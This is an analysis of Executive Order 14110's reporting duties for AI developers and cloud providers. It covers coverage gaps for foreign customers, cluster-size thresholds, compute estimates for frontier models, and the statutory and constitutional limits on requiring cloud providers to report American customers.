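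The government would have heard about large runs almost entirely from American developers, because no foreign developer is publicly known to have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations while Executive Order 14110 was in force. Even if a foreign developer had trained such a model on American machines, the cloud provider might have had nothing to report, because the order's reporting test was harder to meet for providers than for developers.

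The table assumes that both of the Commerce Department's 2024 drafts had become binding and that the run and the cluster were large enough for every duty to apply.

| Who trains, and on whose machines | Who reports the run | Who reports the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| American developer, rented from an American provider | Developer | Provider |
| American developer, its own | Developer | Developer |
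| American developer, rented from a foreign company | Developer | Nobody |
| Foreign developer, rented from an American provider | Provider | Provider |
| Foreign developer, rented through a foreign reseller of American capacity | Provider, passing on the reseller's report | Provider |
| Foreign developer, rented from an American provider's foreign subsidiary | Nobody, unless the subsidiary counts as a reseller | Nobody, unless the American parent owns the cluster |
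| Foreign developer, its own or a foreign company's | Nobody | Nobody |

### American developers

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. All of these companies are American. If OpenAI had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations on Microsoft's machines, OpenAI would have had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security, but Microsoft would not have had to report anything about the run.

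Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 386,000 at the end of 2024. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, the late-2024 chips could together have performed 10^26 operations in less than eight days. OpenAI would not have put all of them on one run, since it also needed them for research and for ChatGPT's users. Under the two drafts, no provider would have had to disclose how much of this capacity OpenAI was renting.

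Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, belong in the second row of the table. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, although they do not give all of that capacity to their leading AI labs, and xAI has its own data centers. Each company would have reported its large runs and any large enough cluster that it acquired or built, so both kinds of report would have relied on the same company's account. The cluster report would have given the government the location and capacity of the machines, which the September 2024 draft does not specifically require in a notice about a run.

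Google's AI lab, Google DeepMind, is based in London, which makes it harder to place in the table. If American staff helped conduct a run, Google would have had to notify the bureau. If an English subsidiary conducted the whole run on its American parent's machines, the parent might have had to file a provider report instead. Either way, anything the government learned about the run would have come from Google.

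An American developer that rented from a foreign cloud company would still have had to report the run, because the September draft bases the duty to report on the nationality of whoever conducts the training, wherever the machines are. But the cloud company that owned the machines would not have been a covered US person, so nobody would have reported the cluster, and the government would have known that a run was planned but not necessarily where.

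### Foreign developers on American machines

For a foreign developer, the nationality of the provider matters more than the location of the machines. If a French company rents machines in Ireland directly from a Delaware corporation, its provider is American and would have had to report under the January 2024 draft rule. If it rents machines in Virginia from a German cloud company, that provider might also count as American, because running a data center in Virginia could make it a US person under the draft's definition.

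If a foreign developer had rented American capacity through a foreign reseller, the government would still have received one report, but the information would have originated with the reseller. The Bureau of Industry and Security's draft would have required the American provider to make "all reasonable efforts" to ensure that its resellers complied. A provider that found evidence of noncompliance would have had to ask the reseller to confirm in writing that it was complying or had fixed the problem. If the reseller still did not comply, the provider would have had to suspend service.

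That procedure depends on someone noticing the training run. A provider can see that a reseller's machines have been busy for three months, but it may not be able to tell whether one customer was training a model on them or fifty customers were running websites.

The draft rule may also leave a gap when a service passes through more than one foreign reseller. Suppose a reseller in Singapore sells to a second reseller in Malaysia, which sells to a developer in Dubai. In its explanation of the draft, the bureau describes a foreign reseller as someone with an account at an American provider, which the Malaysian company does not have. The rule's own definition is wider and would cover any foreign person who opens an infrastructure account to resell the service. Even under that definition, the draft requires the American provider to collect reports from "their foreign resellers", and the Malaysian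 company is the Singapore reseller's customer.

### Foreign developers with no American provider

No one would have had to report a training run by a foreign developer that used its own machines abroad or rented machines from a foreign cloud company with no American presence. The September draft did not cover the developer, and the January draft did not cover the cloud company.

The January draft also left out the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, so its effect would have depended on how a cloud company organized its sales. If a French developer signed with the American parent, the parent would have had to report, but if it signed with the parent's Luxembourg subsidiary for the same kind of chips, perhaps nobody would have had to.

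The bureau's one possible answer to this is that the Luxembourg company might count as a foreign reseller if it sells time on machines that its American parent owns. The draft defines an account as a "formal business relationship" for providing infrastructure, with a record of the transactions, and an agreement between parent and subsidiary could fit that definition. The subsidiary would then have had to send its parent a report on the run. This argument would probably fail if the subsidiary owned the machines and kept them outside the United States, because an American infrastructure product, as the draft defines it, must have an American owner or be on American territory. The bureau did not discuss the point.

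A training run by an American-owned company could also have gone unreported. Suppose the English subsidiary of a Delaware developer rents machines owned by the Irish subsidiary of an American cloud company, and only British engineers in London work on the training. Neither the engineers nor the subsidiaries are US persons, and neither American parent company would have had to report the run.

Reporting rules might also have pushed some developers into this group. When the department first asked for comments in 2021, some respondents warned that its proposed power to restrict foreign customers' accounts would send business to cloud companies headquartered abroad. A training report is a much lighter burden than a ban, but it would still have given a foreign developer that wanted secrecy a reason to switch to one of those companies.

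It might have had trouble finding enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 63 percent of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and about 71 percent at the end of 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that 72 percent of the computing power delivered since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. That leaves roughly 18 percent for everywhere else, some of it in data centers that American companies own. But the world total is so large that a single run of 10^26 operations needs only a small part of it.

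### Which real models were large enough

No public model is known to have passed 10^26 operations before Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) lists Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to do so. In September 2024, the bureau wrote that the threshold exceeded all or virtually all models in use. It cited an April 2024 survey by Epoch AI, in which the largest models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

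Epoch AI later listed 33 public models that it believed were trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the order's threshold. Among those released before Trump revoked the order, Gemini 1.0 Ultra has the highest estimate, at 5 × 10^25. The estimates are 3.8 × 10^25 for both GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, and 3.6 × 10^25 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

These estimates vary in reliability. Llama's comes from its published size and the amount of training data. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI worked backwards from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known totals, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would leave both models below 10^26, but some of the errors were larger. The list has no figure for OpenAI's o1, which was also public by then. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that no released model had crossed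 the threshold.

However, developers had to report training runs, including planned ones, and training comes before release. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Since xAI released the model less than a month after the revocation, it probably did most of the training while the order was in force. If the September draft had been law by the autumn of 2024, xAI would almost certainly have had to include the run in its October notice, which would have covered plans through April. xAI trained the model in its own data center, so no outside cloud provider could have confirmed what it reported.

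On the foreign side, the list contains seven models:

| Model | Developer | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu, China | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance, China | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral, France | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| GLM-4 | Zhipu, China | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Mistral Large | Mistral, France | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei, China | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Metabrain | Aramco, Saudi Arabia | 1.1 × 10^25 |

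The largest used little more than a third of the threshold. On these estimates, American cloud providers would have had no publicly known foreign model to report while the order was in force, even if the January draft had taken effect immediately. They might still have had to report runs that never led to a public model, or proposed deals that could have led to a large run.

Mistral's place in the classification depends on whose machines it used, and there is little public evidence about that. Epoch AI estimated the number of operations used to train Mistral Large from a training budget, partly using the prices of Scaleway, a French cloud company, but this does not prove that Mistral rented from Scaleway. A larger version of the same run would have gone unreported if the provider was French, while an American provider would have been the only one to report it. The same two outcomes would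 be possible for Cohere, a Canadian developer, but none of its models is on the list.

With a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, all seven foreign models and most of the leading American models would have met the operations requirement of the provider test.

No measured public count of models above 10^26 appears to exist today. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has two, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. A later Epoch AI summary names Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26. Beyond those three, there are only projections. In May 2025, Epoch AI expected around 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

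A recent disclosure suggests that the true number may be towards the lower end. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the state of the art. McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing power Anthropic uses for training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. These remarks also cast some doubt on the estimate for Claude Opus 4, which already had a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. If the order's threshold still applied, some of the most capable models would fall below it.

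### A run that only an American would have to report

The order's provisional test for developers depended only on the number of operations, while the test for providers also required a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

Consider a cluster of 25,000 H100 chips. Each has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use for training. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that speed, then

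25,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 = 9.89 × 10^18 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^18) = 1.01 × 10^7 seconds, or about 117 days

The cluster's theoretical maximum is 2.47 × 10^19 operations per second, a quarter of the threshold in the provider test. An American developer that trained a model on it for just over 117 days would have had to report the run. If a French developer had rented the same machines to train an identical model, the provider would not have had to report it. The cluster was also too small for the cluster duty to apply, so none of the three duties would have required anyone to tell the government about the French run.

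A larger cluster finishes sooner:

| H100 chips | Theoretical maximum, operations per second | Days to reach 10^26 | American developer reports its run? | Provider reports a foreign customer's run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 2.5 × 10^19 | 117 | Yes | No |
| 50,000 | 4.9 × 10^19 | 59 | Yes | No |
| 100,000 | 9.9 × 10^19 | 29 | Yes | No |
| 110,000 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 27 | Yes | Yes |

A foreign customer prepared to train for a little over 29 days could therefore have kept its provider from meeting the second condition by renting fewer chips for longer. This would not have required hiding anything or breaking any rule, and the customer might have done it anyway because chips were scarce.

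The number of chips at which the condition begins to apply depends on which operations are counted. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so counting 8-bit operations would lower the number from about 101,000 chips to 50,500. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high again for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Using those speeds would lower the number to about 25,300. The Federal Register text of the September draft excludes sparsity for the cluster duty, but the order's test for providers does not mention it. The cluster of 25,000 chips is below the threshold on all of these counts, but by only 1 percent if sparse 8-bit speeds are used.

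A more serious doubt is what counts as the cluster. The White House's provider test covers machines connected by fast networking within a single data center, without specifying the customer's share of them. If the French developer rents 25,000 chips in a data center where 110,000 are linked together, its provider could reasonably conclude that the training takes place on the larger cluster, and report it. The gap is therefore clearest at providers whose linked machines in any one data center together fall below the threshold. These were probably the great majority of providers in 2024, since the bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded either the model or the cluster threshold.

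The single-data-center condition leaves another gap in the provider test. A provider might have 60,000 H100 chips in each of two neighboring data centers and connect them so that a customer can train one model on all 120,000. Together the chips exceed 10^20 operations per second, but neither data center does alone, so the provider test would not have covered the run. The September draft dropped this condition for cluster owners, who would have had to report the linked machines if the networking was fast enough. It did not change the test for providers, which is in a different part of the order.

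The bureau could have removed these differences through interpretive rules, without another presidential order, but it apparently never issued those rules. According to the January draft, their conditions might include a minimum amount of computing power for pre-training. A rule based only on the number of operations would have required providers to report the French developer's 117-day run.

The provider test was wider than the rule for developers in one respect. It was based on the computing power a model "requires", while the September draft covered developers conducting "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. A developer might pre-train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and fine-tune it months later with another 4 × 10^25. The model would then have required 1.2 × 10^26 operations, although neither stage passes the threshold alone. If the bureau had treated the stages as separate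 runs, an American developer would have had nothing to report, but a provider whose foreign customer did the same training on a large enough cluster might have had to report it. The bureau's definition of a training run is broad enough to cover both stages as one run, but the draft does not say whether developers should add them up.

### Biological models

The order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences applied only to the developer duty, not the provider duty. At the speeds in the worked example, 100 H100 chips would reach it in about 29 days. An American biotechnology company that trained such a model on rented machines would have had to report it, but if a Swiss company had done the same with the same provider, neither the company nor the provider would have had to.

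The September draft also left the American company's run out of the quarterly notices. The bureau planned to ask about biological models in a separate survey, outside the regular schedule. Officials would then have had one source on American biological models and none on foreign ones.

Lowering the number of operations in the provider test alone would not have changed this. The January draft defined the models that providers would have to report by their possible use in malicious cyber activity. Its examples include finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into giving up information, and overloading a website with traffic. A protein-design model has no obvious use in any of these.

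A large enough biological model could also have met the providers' conditions. But Epoch AI searched for biological models above 10^25 operations in mid-2025 and found none, so all publicly known ones were at least ten times too small for a provider to report them under the interim test.

### What cluster reports add for rented machines

When an American developer rents from an American provider, only the cluster duty would have required the provider to report anything, and it would not have required the provider to name its tenants.

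A reader can infer very little about training from the total computing power in the report. A cluster at the threshold, running at 40 percent of its theoretical maximum, performs about 1.26 × 10^27 operations in a year. That is enough for twelve runs of 10^26 operations, but developers use much of their capacity for other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development computing power for research and experiments rather than final training runs.

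Under the September draft, after a company gave notice of a cluster, the bureau would have sent it questions that "must address, but may not be limited to" a list of topics. That wording would have allowed officials to ask a cloud provider who was renting its new cluster, for how long, and whether the tenant, American or foreign, was training a large model. No other provision in either draft could have given the government a provider's account of an American developer's run.

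The bureau does not seem to have written the questions with cloud providers in mind. The listed topics are those the order sets for developers, and none mentions a cluster's location or total computing power. The bureau would have had to rely on the open-ended wording, or on a catch-all topic for national security concerns, even to ask where a cluster was.

A cloud provider that trained no models of its own might also have objected to questions about training. In its explanation of the draft rule, the bureau says that cluster owners have the same reporting obligations as developers to the extent that they are themselves developing dual-use foundation models. This suggests that a company that only rents out machines would not have to report on its tenants' training. But the rule itself does not make this distinction, and one of its topics, "activities related to training", could include a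 tenant's activities as easily as the owner's.

The September draft would also have limited when officials could ask questions. The order applied to anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a large cluster, but the draft would have required notice only for "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Suppose a provider finishes a cluster in March, gives notice on 15 April and names its first tenant in May when the bureau asks. In August the tenant leaves and another developer moves in. The provider has no new cluster, so in October it only has to confirm that it has no further activity to report, and officials get no new opportunity under the draft to ask about the new tenant. They could still have sent a separate survey under the Defense Production Act, as they did in January 2024.

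Providers that had completed their clusters before the rule took effect might not have had to give notice. In its explanation of the rule, the bureau says that companies that "have developed" large clusters would have to submit information, but the rule's text refers only to present and planned activities.

A tenant might have had to report a cluster if renting one counted as "coming into possession" of it. This seems unlikely for an ordinary cloud account, since the provider keeps control of the hardware. It is more plausible when a developer has exclusive use of an entire cluster for several years. If that counted as possession, an American developer would have reported both its run and the cluster, and the provider would have reported the same cluster when it built it. Officials would have learned from the developer which machines it was using, and could have compared the location and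 capacity in the two reports. The draft does not define possession, and the bureau did not say whether it meant to include leases.

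## Did the law force the cloud duty to stop at foreign customers?

The law only partly forced the duty to stop at foreign customers. The statute behind the duty could hardly have supported a rule that made cloud companies report purely American customers. But Executive Order 14110 also drew on the Defense Production Act, which has no such limit. The White House was already using that Act to make cloud companies report their large clusters, and it could have tried to make them report who was training models on those clusters as well.

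A rule that also covered American customers would have faced legal challenges, most seriously under a 1986 privacy law. But that law protects foreign customers too, so it does little to explain why the order covered only them. Biden gave no reason for leaving out American customers, either in the order or in his letter to Congress about it, so the explanation has to be inferred from the statutes and case law.

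### What each statute allows

Section 4.2(a) of the order, on developers and cluster owners, cites the Defense Production Act as a whole. The law firm Covington noted in the week of the signing that the order named no specific provision, and thought section 705 the most relevant. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on that section in its September 2024 draft. Covington also mistakenly placed the cloud duty under the Defense Production Act. Section 4.2(c) begins with a finding about a national emergency, and section 4.2(e) gives the Secretary of Commerce the President's powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

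| | Defense Production Act, section 705 | IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can have to report | Any person | Any person under US jurisdiction |
| Permitted purpose | Administering the Act, including studies of the US industrial base | Dealing with a declared emergency whose source is wholly or substantially abroad |
| Foreign interest in the deal | Not needed | Generally needed |
| Power to regulate or forbid the deal | None | Yes |
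| Longest prison term | One year | 20 years |
| Duration | Congress must keep renewing it | Permanent, but the President must renew each emergency every year |

Either statute can bind an American cloud company. They differ in what the government can make the company report about.

### Why IEEPA could not easily reach American customers

Before using IEEPA's powers, the President must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least in substantial part from outside the United States (50 U.S.C. § 1701). Biden used the emergency that Barack Obama had declared in April 2015 over malicious cyber activity from abroad, and wrote that the new steps addressed the use of American cloud services by "foreign malicious cyber actors". A President may use these powers only to deal with the declared threat, so a rule about American developers would have needed a new declaration.

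A President could perhaps have made a case, based on a foreign threat, for extending the duty to domestic customers. For example, foreign spies have an interest in stealing the weights of American models, and that threat has a foreign source even if the models are in California.

Section 1702 is a bigger obstacle. Apart from some powers over currency and securities, it lets the President investigate and regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or its national "has any interest". Property includes contracts and services, so a French company that rents machines from an American provider has an interest in its rental contract. If a California start-up with only American owners rents the same machines, no foreigner has an interest in the contract, even if foreign spies want to copy the model.

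Congress deliberately left purely domestic transactions out of IEEPA. The Trading with the Enemy Act had given Presidents emergency powers over such transactions since 1933, when Franklin Roosevelt used it to close the country's banks. In 1977 Congress confined that act to wartime and wrote IEEPA for other emergencies. The House committee on the bill listed regulating purely domestic transactions among the powers that IEEPA would not carry over. Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, likewise discusses IEEPA, alongside export controls and the screening of foreign investment, as a way for the President to control foreign access to AI models.

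The law left some room to cover American customers with foreign ties. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court in Chicago let the government use IEEPA to freeze the assets of a charity incorporated in Illinois, because foreigners could have a beneficial interest in them. The Commerce Department might have argued by analogy that the duty could cover an American developer with foreign investors or clients. The January 2024 draft moved slightly in this direction by removing the exemption for American customers with a foreign beneficial owner. But a stake in a company is not the same as an interest in its cloud contract, and it would have been odd for the rule to treat otherwise identical American laboratories differently because one had a foreign investor.

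IEEPA also lets the President demand reports that are "otherwise necessary to enforce" his orders. The identity checks in the January draft depend on a power like this, since a provider has to ask its American customers who they are before it can tell which customers are foreign. The department could have gone further and argued that providers should report every large run because foreign developers might hide behind American front companies. That argument is reasonable for a newly formed Delaware company with no staff and a very large order for chips, but it is a weak reason to make Microsoft report on OpenAI, since nobody doubts who OpenAI is.

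### Could the Defense Production Act have carried the duty instead?

The bureau had used Section 705 for its January 2024 survey. That section lets the President question "any person" as needed to administer the Act, expressly including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The person who reports does not have to be the one whose work the government is studying.

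The bureau read the section as covering more than developers. In the Federal Register, it proposed to collect information from American companies that "have the computing hardware necessary to develop" dual-use foundation models, whether or not they were developing any. A cloud company with a large cluster fits that description. If the government can ask the company where its cluster is and how fast it runs, it can also ask, under the same power, which customers are training models on it.

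The information would also have served the bureau's stated purpose for its rule. The bureau wanted to know how many American companies were developing large models or planning to, so that it could judge whether to stimulate development or support particular kinds of model. A list of customers who had rented enough computing power for a run of 10^26 operations might have turned up a developer that the bureau had not thought to survey. Section 4.2(a) also aimed "to ensure and verify" the availability of safe and reliable AI, and getting a second report from someone other than the developer is a normal way to verify something.

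A cloud reporting duty that also covered domestic customers would have been easy to draft. Section 4.2(a) already had items for developers and cluster owners, and a third could have required anyone who supplied a cluster for a sufficiently large training run to report the customer, the machines and the dates.

A rule of this kind would have had weaknesses that the developer duty did not. One is that section 705 requires officials, before they use the power, to make sure that "no adequate and authoritative data" are already available from a federal or other responsible agency. If a developer had already told the bureau about a run, its cloud provider could have objected that the bureau had the data. The bureau could have answered that an unverified statement from an interested company isn't authoritative, and that it wanted the second report to check the first. The bureau's argument seems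 better, but a court might have disagreed.

Section 705 also only lets the government gather information. The January draft's identity checks and its rule on cutting off resellers regulate the deal itself, which IEEPA allows and section 705 does not. This is a sound legal reason to put the whole foreign-customer program under IEEPA, but it doesn't justify leaving out a simple report on American customers, since the government could require that without the power to stop a sale.

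The penalties under section 705 are also far lighter than those under IEEPA. A company or person that willfully refuses to report can face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A domestic rule would have relied more on the providers' wish to stay on good terms with the government, one of their largest customers.

### The dispute over using the Act for AI at all

These arguments assume that the Act could support the developer duty, which critics of the order disputed. In March 2024, Republicans on a House Oversight subcommittee titled a hearing on the order "White House Overreach on AI".

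The objection starts from the history of the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to get industry to make what the military needed. The President's main remaining powers under the Act are to make companies put government contracts first and to offer loans, purchases and subsidies to increase supply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Information gathering is among the general provisions that support those powers. A critic can accept that the government may ask a steelmaker how much armor plate it could produce, and still deny that the Act lets officials ask a software company whether its chatbot helps people make biological weapons. The question about chatbots looks like safety regulation, which Congress had not enacted for AI.

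In September 2024, the bureau wrote that manufacturers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI models to make their equipment more accurate and maneuverable, and that makers of satellites and radar used them to separate signals from noise. Larger models could improve these products further, so the bureau argued that the government had to know whether such models would be available to defense companies. The government also had to know whether the models were reliable, because a model that behaves unpredictably in a weapon can kill people, and whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them. The bureau also argued that defense companies had to prepare for adversaries who used the same kind of model to develop weapons, and it used this point to justify asking for the results of tests on biological weapons and self-replication.

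The case is strong on availability and reliability, since a defense ministry buying a product has good reason to ask how the maker tested it. The case is weaker on dangerous capabilities, where the bureau had to argue that knowing about them would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counteract them. Still, the Act's broad definition of national defense helps the government. It includes homeland security and "any directly related activity", and Congress extended it to the protection of critical infrastructure.

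Critics could also argue that "studies" have a beginning and an end, whereas the September draft would have required companies to report every quarter for as long as they trained large models. The bureau called this an "ongoing assessment", but the text of section 705 offers a better answer. Congress wrote that the power "includes" industry studies, which does not limit it to them. It also let the President collect information "by regulation", which suggests that standing rules are allowed.

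Two recent Supreme Court decisions would have helped a challenger. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires an agency to have clear authorization from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), decided less than three months before the bureau published its draft, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Neither decision would necessarily have defeated the rule. A reporting requirement for at most 15 companies is much smaller than the reorganization of the power industry at issue in *West Virginia*. And Congress expressly left it to the President's "discretion" to decide what information is necessary or appropriate, rather than merely leaving the statute ambiguous.

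Administrations of both parties have read the Act broadly in other fields. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow objects that they have used it to subsidize favored industries under "an ever-expanding definition of national defense". According to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the Trump administration has since used it for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, power lines in Virginia and up to $425 million of upgrades to coal-fired power plants. If a pipeline for household gas counts as national defense, a model that can find software vulnerabilities seems to count too. But those projects used the Act's spending powers, and repeated broad use of the Act doesn't make that use lawful. No court appears to have ruled on the AI reports before Trump revoked the order.

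This dispute has limited bearing on why the cloud duty left out American customers. If AI reporting is outside the Act, the developer and cluster duties were unlawful too. If the Act does cover it, a cloud provider's report about an American developer has nearly as good a legal basis as the developer's own. The drafters may still have been cautious. The companies that built the largest models were cooperating with the White House and had little desire to sue. Requiring cloud companies to report on American customers would have given more people a reason to sue, and a loss in court could have ended the developer duty as well. There is no public evidence that the drafters reasoned this way.

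### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 poses the most serious obstacle of any privacy law. Under 18 U.S.C. 2702, a company that sells computer storage or processing to the public, as cloud infrastructure providers do, may not knowingly give a government agency records about a customer unless an exception applies.

The cluster duty does not raise this problem, because the location and speed of a provider's own machines are not records about a customer. Tenants' names are such records, and a wish to avoid conflict with the Act could explain why the order did not require cluster owners to report who was renting from them.

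The exceptions cover customer consent, emergencies in which someone may die or be seriously injured, and certain kinds of legal process. There is no general exception for reports that another law requires. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, by contrast, allows banks to make any report that a federal statute or rule requires. Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal that cloud companies monitor their customers as banks do would have needed a similar exception or a way to work without one.

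There are possible ways around it. With an administrative subpoena authorized by a federal statute, an agency can obtain a customer's

- name and address;
- network addresses and means of payment;
- session times and durations; and
- start date and types of service.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act authorizes subpoenas, so the Commerce Department could have tried to subpoena Microsoft's records of OpenAI's account. Those records would have given it much of what it needed to estimate the largest run that OpenAI could have carried out on Microsoft's cloud. The list of records available by subpoena does not clearly include the number of machines, though "types of service" might cover it. For most other records, officials need the customer's consent, a warrant or a court order. Training a large model is not a crime, and a court order requires facts that make the records relevant to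 a criminal investigation.

A subpoena about one customer is also quite different from a standing rule that makes every provider report every large run. The rule would have had to depend on consent, which providers could have written into their contracts. The bureau could instead have asked the developer for its cloud invoices, because the Stored Communications Act restricts what the provider may hand over but not what the customer may, and the developer duty already covered "information, reports, or records". However, a developer that wanted to mislead the government could alter an invoice, but not a record that came straight from the provider.

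Some large rentals may be outside the Act, which applies to services offered "to the public". A company that builds one data center for one developer under a long-term contract could argue that it does not offer that data center's services to the public.

None of this depends on the customer's nationality, because the Act protects customers and subscribers without requiring them to be American. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court held that Microsoft could not release the emails of an Indian citizen imprisoned abroad, because the wider statute to which the Act belongs also protects foreigners. That case involved a private lawsuit and the contents of messages, but the court based its reasoning on the statute's phrase "any person".

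So the January 2024 draft had the same problem with foreign customers. Many of the customer details in the provider's report are on the subpoena list, but the draft required them without a subpoena. The report's details about the training run are not on the list.

The government could have answered that IEEPA expressly lets the President require reports, and that American companies have long reported foreigners' blocked property under sanctions rules. But section 705 also expressly allows the government to require reports. Neither statute mentions the Stored Communications Act, and both predate it. Courts tend to give Presidents more latitude when a threat comes from abroad, so the government's argument might have fared somewhat better under IEEPA, but that would not have made one duty lawful and the other plainly unlawful.

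### Constitutional limits

The Constitution distinguishes between Americans and some foreigners. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from American agents. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), it held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A developer in San Francisco could have raised both amendments against a report about its training run, while a developer in Paris would have had trouble relying on either. The Court has not settled how *Verdugo-Urquidez* applies to a foreigner's records on a server in Virginia.

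The San Francisco developer would probably have lost a Fourth Amendment challenge. Under *United States v. Miller* (1976), a customer generally has no constitutional right to privacy in a bank's records of their account. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) made an exception for the detailed location history that mobile phones produce, because it reveals so much about a person's private life. A record of how many chips a company rented in March contains nothing comparable.

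Bulk reporting by an intermediary also has a precedent. Since the early 1970s, banks have had to report large cash transactions by their American customers to the Treasury, and the Supreme Court upheld this requirement against the banks' own claims in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). But the Court did not decide the depositors' claims, because none of them had shown that the requirement affected them. Two of the justices in the majority also warned that a significant extension of the reports would raise difficult constitutional questions. A cloud rule confined to runs of 10^26 operations would have produced a handful of reports a year, far fewer than the reports on cash transactions that worried them.

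Cloud providers have their own constitutional rights, which don't depend on their customers' nationality. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the rule because hotels could not ask a neutral official to review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it. A cloud provider could have made the same objection to a duty to report its customers, whether foreign or American. However, since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Court has let agencies demand reports from companies as long as the agency has authority over the matter and the demand is specific and relevant.

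The First Amendment argument is that the government may not force people to speak or to reveal their associations without good reason. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected California's demand that charities disclose their major donors to the state, partly because officials collected the names from every charity and seldom used them. Renting chips is a commercial relationship, and a confidential factual report about it is very different from a list of political donors. The bureau had promised confidential treatment for everything companies submitted under the September draft, as section 705 provides, which would also have answered some objections about trade secrets.

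American customers therefore had constitutional arguments that foreign customers lacked, though not especially strong ones. A careful government lawyer would have seen this as a reason to keep a domestic rule narrow and include a way to contest a demand, more than as a reason to have no rule.

### Has the Act's information power survived?

The Defense Production Act was in force the whole time Executive Order 14110 was in effect, so the Act's expiry date did not influence the drafting. That date does affect whether a President could order similar reports now.

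Congress did not renew the Act by 30 September 2025, so it lapsed from October to November. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts this as one of at least two lapses in the past 40 years. Congress then revived the Act until 30 January 2026, and in December 2025 extended it to 30 September 2026.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft from August, moves the Defense Production Act's expiry date again, to 11 December 2026. The stopgap spending act that the House passed on 1 September includes a division with the same title, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Roll Call reported that the administration was still announcing awards under the Act in late October. The extension has therefore almost certainly taken effect, leaving the Act in force on 5 December 2026, six days before it expires.

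The Defense Production Act's power to collect information, in section 705, might continue after the Act expires. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that do not expire with the rest, and section 705 is not among them. But section 705 gives the President this power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". One reading is that section 705 expires with the rest of the Act, so the two extra years mean nothing. The other reading gives every word some effect by letting officials keep collecting information for two years after the other powers end.

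A pending bill, H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, would renew the expiring powers for longer, to 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but in August the Senate still had no companion bill. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the bill describes new limits on when the President can put government contracts first, but mentions none on demanding information from companies.

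The bureau still runs industrial surveys. In November 2026 the Department of War announced that it and the bureau would survey about 500 manufacturers on the obstacles to 3D printing for defense. Newsroom America files the release under the Defense Production Act. Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended the instruction to collect AI reports but did not remove the power to give such an instruction again.

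### Law or choice?

IEEPA is why section 4.2(c) uses the words "foreign person." That statute does not cover a rental between two American companies, so the drafters could not have deleted "foreign" without also changing other parts of the provision.

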